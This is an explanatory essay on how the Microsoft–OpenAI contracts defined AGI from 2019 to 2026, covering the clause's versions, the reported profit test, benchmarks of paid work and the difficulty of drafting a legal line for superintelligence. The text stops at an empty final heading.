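# How the Microsoft–OpenAI agreements defined AGI, and what they teach about a legal line at superintelligence

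## The AGI clause and its history, 2019 to 2026

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI that would change the two companies' rights once OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). For most of the clause's history, this meant Microsoft would lose licence rights. The companies signed the first version in July 2019. They reportedly added a profit test in 2023, and in October 2025 they agreed that an expert panel would check any claim that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they agreed that OpenAI's remaining payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on any advance in its technology. OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, and nobody invoked the clause.

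The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (Field, 2026). The phrase comes almost word for word from OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. Other people use the term more loosely, and so did OpenAI. Its post announcing the Microsoft deal (OpenAI, 2019) described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person, which is a different test from the contract's.

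Superintelligence, a stronger notion than AGI, means AI that far exceeds humans across most or all cognitive work. Proposed laws word the definition differently, and industry usage is no more consistent. *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column in The Daily Star, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now talks of systems that do things humans cannot, or that would make a better US president than a human. The column describes that definition as vague too.

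A law forbidding superintelligence would need a superintelligence line, meaning a legal boundary between AI that developers may build and AI that they may not. Somebody would then have to decide which side a particular system fell on. There is little experience of doing this. Most definitions of AGI appear in papers, talks and company posts, where a vague definition has no consequences for its author. The Microsoft–OpenAI clause is a rare case in which two parties with good lawyers wrote a boundary on AI capability into a binding contract and made licences and very large payments depend on it. AGI was the contract's trigger, the event that changes legal rights or duties once someone establishes that it has happened.

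It is not quite the only case, since The Information, a technology news site, reported that a large Amazon contribution to OpenAI's 2026 fundraising could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, according to the same column. The comparison with a statute is also loose. Crossing the contract's line would have moved money and intellectual property between two companies, whereas crossing the line in a prohibition would be an offence. The two companies could also change their line whenever both agreed to, and they did.

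### The parties and their reasons

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. The best account of what followed is the judge's summary of undisputed facts in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against the company. The founders wanted somebody other than Google to develop AGI, and they agreed that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain. By 2017 they had concluded that donations would never cover the cost of developing it.

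OpenAI's founders also argued over who would control AGI if they built it. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his proposed terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk left the board in February 2018. The founders had therefore been debating how to keep AGI out of any one party's hands well before Microsoft invested.

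In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and moved its staff and substantially all of its intellectual property into it. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. An OpenAI witness put the cap "north of $250 billion". A draft term sheet that Altman had sent Musk in August 2018, also on The Verge's list, ranked the mission above any duty to make a profit. It advised investors to think of their money as a donation, since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

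Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with rights to up to $20 billion in profits. The companies also signed a Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement. Under it, Microsoft would build OpenAI a supercomputer and become its exclusive cloud provider, in return for an exclusive licence to commercialise one OpenAI model for one year.

In the July 2019 post, Brockman explained why OpenAI limited the licence. The company needed a great deal of capital for computing, and the obvious way to get it was to build a product, but that would change the company's focus. OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Taken together, the terms of the profit cap and the licence suggest a second reason, though Brockman's post gives only the first. The cap limited what an investor could take out of OpenAI, but not what Microsoft could earn by selling OpenAI's models to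 its own customers. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had noticed this. In a July 2019 email to colleagues, which GeekWire reported from court documents in the lawsuit, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A licence with no end point could therefore have given Microsoft most of the commercial value of AGI despite the cap, and ending the licence at AGI prevented that.

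Microsoft seems to have agreed to the clause mostly because its executives did not expect it to matter, which made it a small concession for a quick way to catch up with Google. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders thought of AGI as a fantasy. The emails that GeekWire read fit this account. In early 2018 Harry Shum, then head of AI research at Microsoft, told colleagues that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". The executives were worried about Google instead. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" after studying how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, forwarded the email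 to Hood to explain the investment.

In 2021 Microsoft invested another $2 billion, with rights to redeem up to $12 billion, and the parties widened its rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion more, with rights to redeem up to $60 billion, a ceiling that would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The parties also widened the licence again. The clause, which had first put at risk a one-year licence to a single model, now put at risk Microsoft's rights to the technology in its main AI products.

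OpenAI restructured again in October 2025. Its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept a minority stake. Microsoft held roughly 27% after the change, a stake OpenAI (2025) valued at about $135 billion. The conversion needed Microsoft's consent because its share of the partners' capital had given it an effective veto over major decisions since 2019.

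### The versions

On the day of the last amendment, the developer Simon Willison traced the clause's public wordings in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the basis for most of the table below. The definition in the 2019 contract became public the following week.

| Date | Document | Terms on AGI | How the terms became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI's charter (not a contract) | AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". | OpenAI published it. |
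| July 2019 | First Microsoft–OpenAI contract, 36 pages | The charter's definition, in the singular. OpenAI licenses only "pre-AGI technologies". | OpenAI's announcement in 2019; the contract itself as a trial exhibit in May 2026 |
| 2023 | Amended agreement | AGI arrives only when OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. | Press report in December 2024, from documents OpenAI gave investors |
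| 28 October 2025 | New definitive agreement | An independent expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft keeps rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to research methods end at verification or in 2030, whichever comes first. Revenue sharing ends at verification. | Company announcement |
| 27 February 2026 | Joint statement | The definition of AGI and the process for establishing it stay the same. | Company announcement |
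| 27 April 2026 | Amendment | OpenAI's revenue-share payments run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. | Company announcement |

### How good the evidence is for each version

The 2019 definition is the best documented, because the contract itself is now public. It stayed private for almost seven years. Until then, outsiders had Brockman's phrase about "pre-AGI technologies" and OpenAI's statement, which Fortune (2024) repeated, that Microsoft's licence would expire at AGI. The contract became public through Musk's lawsuit. He filed a first *Complaint* (2024) in a San Francisco state court that February and moved to federal court in August. Before the trial, the federal judge's *Pretrial Order No 1* (2026) required counsel to release each day's admitted exhibits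 by three in the afternoon. The contract was released under that rule around 5 May 2026. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, the live coverage by Lopatto and Field (2026), reports that it came up during video testimony about corporate documents.

The judge's order is the most reliable source for money and dates, but it is much less useful on the AGI clause. Musk was suing over what became of his donations, and the judge did not mention AGI as a limit on the licence when recounting the Microsoft relationship. The order confirms that the parties amended the collaboration agreement in 2021 and 2023. The judge described those amendments as providing more supercomputing and wider intellectual property rights, and did not mention any change to the AGI terms.

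The 2023 version is therefore the least well sourced. The Information reported the profit test in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, so the report is evidence of how OpenAI described the contract and only indirect evidence of the contract itself. Accounts of the report also differ. In the passage that Willison reproduces, AGI is achieved "only when" the systems can earn the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the profit target as an addition to the older wording about outperforming humans. Whether the target replaced that wording or was added to it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to learn from the definition.

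The judge's order gives some independent support for at least the size of the number, about $100 billion. It lists ceilings on Microsoft's redemption rights of $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion, which add up to $92 billion before the yearly increases. That leaves little room for the other early investors under a total of about $100 billion, but the two figures are of the same order of magnitude.

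Reports also conflict on what Microsoft would have lost. Fortune wrote that the whole licence would expire. GeekWire wrote that a declaration by OpenAI's board would have cut Microsoft off from future models, which implies that it could have kept the ones it had. According to The Decoder, an unnamed source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati also gave 2030 as the end of Microsoft's access, but wrote that OpenAI's board could end it earlier by deciding that AGI had arrived. Their version is the easiest to reconcile with the others, since a licence can have both a fixed end date and an early exit, but it still relies on reporting about a contract that neither company had released.

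From October 2025 onwards, the sources are the companies' own announcements, which are first-hand and deliberate but consist of short lists of bullet points. The October post does not name the panel members or define AGI. It mentions limits on the computing power Microsoft may use if it builds AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property before a declaration, but describes them only as well above what developers then used to train leading models. The joint statement that OpenAI (2026) posted four months later said that the contractual definition had not changed, but the public had never seen the definition in force. Such summaries are also easy to misread. GeekWire reported that the panel would make the declaration, but under the announced terms OpenAI makes it and the panel verifies it.

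OpenAI's (2026) April announcement of the amended agreement did not use the term AGI, though its phrase "technology progress" must include it. Willison took the phrase to mean that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell", and The Verge came to the same conclusion. They are clearly right about the payments, which now have a fixed end date and a fixed cap. But under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's rights to research methods could end early if the panel verified AGI, and the April announcement covers only the rights to models and products. Neither company has said whether the panel still has any function. The answer would be in the October 2025 agreement and the April 2026 amendment, but the companies have not published either text, just as they have not published the AGI terms of 2023.

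## Writing the definition in words

The 2019 contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, somebody has to decide how much autonomy is enough, what counts as outperforming, which humans to compare the system with, which work has economic value, and how much of that work counts as "most". These questions mattered little in 2019, because no AI system came close to meeting the definition on any reading. By 2026 the answer could depend on the reading chosen. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, scored 84.9% on one broad test of paid work and 6.3% on another.

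### Two tests of paid work

The 84.9% comes from GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from economically important US jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked about five occupations that consist mostly of computer work and pay the most in total wages. Together, these 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own jobs. The tasks that Brand and Burnham (2026) describe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* include a price quote from a medical equipment maker and a reply to a question about a retirement savings plan.

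A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Brand and Burnham put the top score at 74% in February 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5's 84.9% was a record.

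The 6.3% comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 projects that people had already finished, mostly for pay. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations and audio mixes, and each comes with a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished version. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators judge whether an AI agent's version is at least as good as the freelancer's, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

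The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 8.3% and its Fable 5 15.8%. Some press reports give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had graded only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%.

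Both sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

Most of the gap between the two tests probably comes from the kind of output they require. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and produce text or office files. Evaluators had to be able to judge Remote Labor Index projects by looking or listening, so those projects lean towards multimedia, which models handle less well. Brand and Burnham also pointed to the greater length of the freelance projects, but the Center for AI Safety later found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. For example, the models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The software available to the models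 also matters. In the early runs, agents worked on a Linux desktop without Photoshop and had to use free substitutes.

The tests also suit different readings of the contract. GDPval is better evidence about breadth, because it covers occupations chosen by their share of the country's wages. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence about autonomy, because the agent has to turn a brief into work a client could use, with nobody to fix it. In a dispute in mid-2026, OpenAI could have cited GDPval to support a declaration and Microsoft could have cited the Remote Labor Index against it, without either company misreading the contract.

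Both teams still needed human judges, and human judges also disagree with each other. The Center for AI Safety tuned an AI judge on older models until its pass rate matched the human one, but on GPT-5.5 the same judge passed 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human figure. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed in 94.4% of cases, but nearly every project was then a clear failure. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as the AI's work improves. Anyone who had to verify a declaration would have the same difficulty, because work from a system near the line is the hardest to judge.

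### The sentence, term by term

A system might count as "highly autonomous" if it takes a task from instructions to finished product without help. GPT-5.5 does that on GDPval. But an employer who calls an employee highly autonomous usually also means that the person finds out what needs doing, asks the right questions and keeps a project going among colleagues for months. GDPval does not test this, because each prompt supplies the full context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. Mazeika and colleagues likewise excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham concluded that even very high scores on such tests would mean people delegating more tasks to AI, but would not show that AI could do whole jobs.

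The word "system" is also ambiguous. OpenAI's charter uses "systems" and the contract uses "a system", which suggests that one system must do most of the work by itself, but it is unclear where one system ends. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 1.7% of Remote Labor Index projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard. In the typed-command setup, agents used a separate Google model to make videos. That video work should count towards GPT-5's score if "a system" can be a product assembled from several models, but not if it means the model alone.

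Whether a system meets the definition can depend on whether "outperforms" includes ties. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 won 50% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals and tied another 21%. If ties count, it did at least as well as the professionals on 71% of the work, which is clearly "most". But in ordinary English, to outperform someone is to do better than they do, and the model did better on exactly half, which is not "most". The usual scores on both tests count ties as successes, so a party that relied on them would need to argue that matching the professionals is enough.

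The word could also refer to value for money. A slightly worse report at a hundredth of the price might be the better buy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is already not justified for many tasks.

The contract does not say which "humans" it means. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years in the job and a record of promotion, so 84.9% is a score against experienced practitioners. The same model would presumably do better against an average worker and worse against the best accountant or lawyer in the country. A system that beats the average worker in every occupation but the best worker in none is AGI if "humans" means average workers, and falls well short if it means the best ones. The Daily Star's column paraphrases the clause as a system that can "outperform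 most humans" and then asks what "most people" means, but in the contract "most" applies to the work, and "humans" has no qualifier.

The biggest question about "economically valuable work" is whether it includes physical labour, which both tests leave out. If nursing, building and farming count, software without a robot body may never qualify, however well it does office work. If only work at a computer counts, there already seems to be a strong case that GPT-5.5 qualifies, based on its GDPval score.

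People also disagree about what makes work valuable. GDPval used share of GDP and total wages. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call that a mistake because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields that can profit most from the best models. Their test therefore covers eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and skips government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when the test came out in November 2026. That is much lower than the GDPval score, but some of the difference must come from harder tasks rather than the different weighting.

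### "Most" in an economy of five occupations

A numerical example shows the problem with "most". Suppose an economy has 100 workers in five occupations. Everyone works the same hours, and within each occupation pay is spread evenly over the work. The last column gives the share of each occupation's work on which an AI system outperforms the people who do it.

| Occupation | Workers | Average pay | Wage bill | Share of work on which the system outperforms |
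|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | 90% |
| Customer service agents | 25 | $40,000 | $1.0 million | 80% |
| Accountants | 10 | $90,000 | $0.9 million | 70% |
| Nurses | 20 | $90,000 | $1.8 million | 10% |
| Managers | 15 | $180,000 | $2.7 million | 20% |
| Total | 100 | | $7.6 million | |

Measured in hours, the system outperforms people on work equal to that of 59 of the 100 workers: 27 clerks, 20 agents, 7 accountants, 2 nurses and 3 managers. Measured in wages, its share is $1.08 million + $0.80 million + $0.63 million + $0.18 million + $0.54 million, or $3.23 million out of $7.6 million. The system is strongest at the work that pays least, so its share is more than half by hours but less than half by wages.

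| Reading of "most" | Result | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Most working hours | 59% | Yes |
| Most wages | 42.5% | No |
| Most occupations, if the system wins more than half the work in each | 3 of 5 | Yes |
| Most occupations, if the system must do the whole job | 0 of 5 | No |
| Most wages, leaving out nursing as physical work | 52.6% | Yes |

The phrase "economically valuable" is some reason to measure work by wages rather than hours, but it could equally mean paid work, as opposed to hobbies and housework.

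The date of the measurement matters too. Suppose employers start using the system and cut the clerks from 30 to 10 and the agents from 25 to 10. The system is as good as before, but it now wins the equivalent of 29 workers' hours out of 65, or 45%. A system that had qualified on the hours reading would stop qualifying because employers used it. A drafter could avoid this by fixing the list of occupations and wages at the date of signing, but the parties would then be measuring the system against an economy that might have changed a great deal since. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was already shifting as AI use grew. Mazeika and colleagues raise a related worry with the example of the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could do none of the new work they moved on to. A calculator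 could have scored well on a fixed list of jobs from that time.

Crossing the halfway point would not be a visible event either. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that performance mostly rose gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of AI suddenly mastering a narrow group of them. That suggests a system at 49% would look much like one at 51%, and that how the definition is read could matter more than another year of progress.

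### Other ways to define AGI

Several researchers have written definitions that avoid some of these problems. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a scale called Levels of AGI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale, which runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, where a system outperforms 100% of humans. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require a system to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. Every level has a narrow version and a general one. The chess computer Deep Blue reached the 99th percentile in a narrow field, but no system had reached the general version of that level.

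The percentiles specify which humans to compare with, and a contract could attach different consequences to each level. The scale is much less exact about breadth, because a general system has to perform a wide range of tasks and somebody still has to choose them. DeepMind researchers returned to the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match and cites the needs of policymakers as one reason for it.

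*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI without reference to work, as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the tests that psychologists use on people, covering ten areas such as reasoning, knowledge and memory, and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates this approach highly for specifying which people AI is compared with. It also notes that the definition leaves open whether answering prompts well is enough, which is the autonomy problem again. The systems in the 2025 study fell short of AGI because their abilities were so uneven, with long-term memory among the weakest.

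Even a score like this depends on how its parts are combined, which is a choice much like the choice of "most". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows model scores changing with the averaging rule. Take a system that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 in four areas. The ordinary average is 70. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is 52. The harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight, is 30. The ordinary average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another much more than the other two do. Which one is right depends on whether a very good reasoner with almost no memory is most of the way to general intelligence or has barely started.

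A system could also meet the definition in *A Definition of AGI* without meeting the contract's, or the reverse. Few well-educated adults can do accounting as well as accountants and also draw plans as well as architects. A system could therefore match a well-educated adult in every area, and so meet the paper's definition, but still do worse than professionals in most occupations and fail the contract's. A system with poor long-term memory could meet only the contract's definition, if most paid tasks turned out not to need long-term memory.

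OpenAI has a scale of its own. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems about as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting on a user's behalf.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

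OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second. The levels describe kinds of ability without setting a pass mark, so they would be hard to use as a trigger. An OpenAI paper on levels of capability still became a point of friction with Microsoft. The fifth level, doing the work of an organisation, requires more than the contract did on most readings, because that work includes the coordination that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out.

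### What Altman and Nadella said

The heads of the two companies have used the term in ways that no single definition covers. In February 2025, on the Dwarkesh Patel podcast, Nadella dismissed the idea of a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He said the real test was the world economy growing by 10%, about three times its usual rate.

Altman's position changed from month to month. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* collects several of the remarks. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and that the first AGI would be one in a series of increasingly useful systems. In August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". That autumn Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant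 when the time came. Late in 2025, according to the column in The Daily Star, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that people had not really noticed. A few months later he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim to have built it.

Altman's test is the closer of the two to the contract, which defines AGI by how well a system performs at work and doesn't mention economic growth. Growth also depends on how fast people adopt a technology. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, which is why they measured what models can do rather than growth. A system could meet the definition long before growth reached 10%, or without growth ever reaching it. But Altman's claim is true only if "autonomous" and "work" are read generously. At the end of 2025, the best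 agents were still failing more than 95% of the Remote Labor Index projects.

Both men also had money at stake. Microsoft would have benefited from a test that OpenAI might not pass before Microsoft's licence expired, and OpenAI from one it could pass early. Altman's remark had no legal effect because OpenAI never turned it into a declaration.

### A vague standard or a precise rule

Lawyers call a term like "most economically valuable work" a standard. A standard states the aim and leaves someone to judge each case afterwards, while a rule settles the answer in advance. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and "do not exceed 50 km/h" is a rule. The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so writing a rule is worthwhile mainly for situations that come up often.

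By that argument, the 2019 drafters made a reasonable choice. AGI would arrive once at most, and a precise definition would have meant a long negotiation about an event that one side hardly believed would happen. The vague wording let each company sign with its own idea of what AGI was.

The problem came later, when AGI no longer seemed remote and far more money depended on it. By 2025 the companies were in bitter negotiations, partly because they could not agree on what the term meant, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarises. The column in The Daily Star compares this with catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster. Early bonds had unclear terms, and one reinsurer fought its bondholders for five years over what the bonds covered after a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved to triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed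 at a named place. Buyers of drug companies similarly make part of the price depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

Those triggers work because the wind gauge and the regulator already exist and neither party controls them. AGI had nothing like that in 2019. GDPval came six years later, and OpenAI built it. Even with a test available, a precise rule might have settled the matter at the wrong time. Suppose the contract had required a model to win or tie half of GDPval's comparisons. The best model scored 47.6% in the October 2025 paper and 74% by February 2026, so the requirement would have been met between those dates, when the best agent could complete only about 4% of the freelance projects. The companies would have had a clear answer that many people would have called false. A standard would let the companies consider both tests, but they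 might weigh them differently.

For a statute, Kaplow's reasoning points towards a rule. A law against superintelligence would apply to every developer and every new model, and developers would need to know before training a model whether it would be legal. The Microsoft–OpenAI contract governed a single event, but by 2023 the two companies had reportedly tried something closer to a rule when they tied AGI to a sum of money.

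## Replacing the words with a number: the $100 billion profit test

In December 2024, The Information reported that the test was whether OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A second report, in June 2025, called the test "Sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises the second report, OpenAI's board would decide whether a system passed, using a method that Microsoft had to approve.

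The profit test is an odd definition of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a term in an investment deal. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, so once it had paid them all up to the cap, it would owe them nothing more. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine in which OpenAI's board hands the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". Under the profit test, some of Microsoft's rights would end at roughly the point where OpenAI could make that payment.

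### Where the figure comes from

Most of the $100 billion was Microsoft's. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* gives caps on Microsoft's returns that total $92 billion, set at 20 times its 2019 investment and six times each of its 2021 and 2023 investments.

The same $92 billion total came up at the trial in May 2026, when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Nadella about a January 2023 memo in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had given the figure to the company's board. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls it a target, and GeekWire calls it a projection. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, calls it a "target redemption amount". The judge's order describes rights to redeem "up to" the ceilings, so $92 billion was probably the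 most Microsoft could collect before the yearly increases began, rather than what it expected to collect. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. Quartz (2026) reported recorded testimony in which a Microsoft executive said the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through OpenAI.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay every investor in full. An OpenAI witness similarly put the overall cap "north of $250 billion." The threshold was therefore about $100 billion if only the earliest investors counted, as the December 2024 report specifies, and nearly three times that if all of them did.

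The published descriptions of the test do not make clear whether the board should count OpenAI's profits or only the earliest investors' share of them. If those investors received half of each dollar of profit, for example, OpenAI would have to earn $200 billion before they collected $100 billion.

The ceiling also rose over time, and the sources differ on how fast. The judge's order applies a 20% yearly increase from January 2025 to the $60 billion from the 2023 investment, while press accounts of the memo apply it to the whole $92 billion. The table shows both versions, ignoring inflation adjustments and assuming that the first increase came in January 2025 and that OpenAI had paid nothing out.

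| Date | Microsoft's ceiling if only the $60 billion grows | Microsoft's ceiling if all $92 billion grows |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| January 2025 | $104 billion | $110 billion |
| January 2026 | $118 billion | $132 billion |
| January 2027 | $136 billion | $159 billion |
| January 2028 | $156 billion | $191 billion |

The later rows never came into force, because the October 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave investors ordinary shares. But if the contract tied the threshold to the caps, a system that passed in 2024 might have failed in 2025 even if neither the system nor the market had changed. After the restructuring, the threshold would have depended on caps that no longer existed.

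### Ability to earn, not profit earned

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's board only had to find that the system was capable of earning the $100 billion in profit, not that it had already done so. Many summaries got this wrong. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reported that the companies would treat a model as AGI once it had generated at least $100 billion in profit. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* described the test as OpenAI generating at least $100 billion, and guessed that this meant every year. The phrase "maximum total profits" suggests a cumulative sum instead, though none of the reports gives a period.

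The mistake makes the clause look less useful to OpenAI than it was. The company expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If the test had required $100 billion in profit already earned, OpenAI could hardly have passed it before the 2030s, when Microsoft's access was due to end anyway. Because the test was about the ability to earn that profit, the board could in principle have made its finding in a year when OpenAI lost money.

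The contract set a number, but nobody could measure the future profits it applied to, so the evidence for meeting the test would have been mostly a forecast. The board would have had to estimate how many customers would buy the system, what they would pay, what it would cost to run and how long the sales would last. Accountants can check past profits against bank records and invoices. They can also check whether a forecast follows from its assumptions, but the assumptions themselves are open to argument.

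The number was also not very high for a test of general intelligence. Apple has made far more than $100 billion in total from the iPhone, so a product can earn that much without outperforming humans at most work.

### How the profit test fitted with the charter's words

Accounts of the December 2024 report differ on whether the profit test replaced the definition in the 2019 contract or was added to it, as in The Decoder's summary. The June 2025 report supports a third reading, in which the two tests had different consequences. OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access to the company's technology by finding that OpenAI had reached AGI, while a finding of "sufficient AGI", the profit test, would end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

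The accounts give different answers whenever a system passes one test and fails the other:

| Account | System outperforms people but could not earn the sum | System could earn the sum but does not outperform people |
|---|---|---|
| Profit test replaced the definition | Not AGI | AGI |
| Profit test was added to the definition | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| Separate consequences | AGI: Microsoft could lose access | Sufficient AGI: Microsoft loses exclusivity |

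The two tests seem most likely to have had separate consequences. That account is the most detailed, and it explains why the second test had its own name. It also fits the 2025 dispute, in which Altman suggested that AGI was in sight and Nadella called such claims hype. If only the ability to earn $100 billion had counted, the two companies would presumably have argued about sales forecasts instead.

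OpenAI's October 2025 announcement offers some support. OpenAI listed Microsoft's exclusive rights "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" among the terms the new agreement preserved, which suggests that the earlier terms also ended exclusivity at some form of AGI. It also wrote that Microsoft's rights to models "now" included models built after AGI, so the earlier rights apparently did not cover them.

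Molo's account at the trial suggests the opposite. He told the court that the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology and that this access now included AGI. The unnamed source who told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030 implied much the same. If they were right, a finding of AGI after 2023 would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity but not its access. Molo had a reason to describe Microsoft's rights broadly, because he was arguing that the company had done very well out of OpenAI. The companies' word "now" is probably better evidence, but it comes from a bullet point, and only the text of the 2023 agreement could settle the question.

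The Information's two reports do agree that the test dates from 2023 and concerned the ability to earn profits rather than past earnings. It is unknown whether the test survived the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition was unchanged, but they were comparing it with the October 2025 terms, so the statement would have been true whether they had kept the profit test in October or dropped it.

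### Where profit and ability come apart

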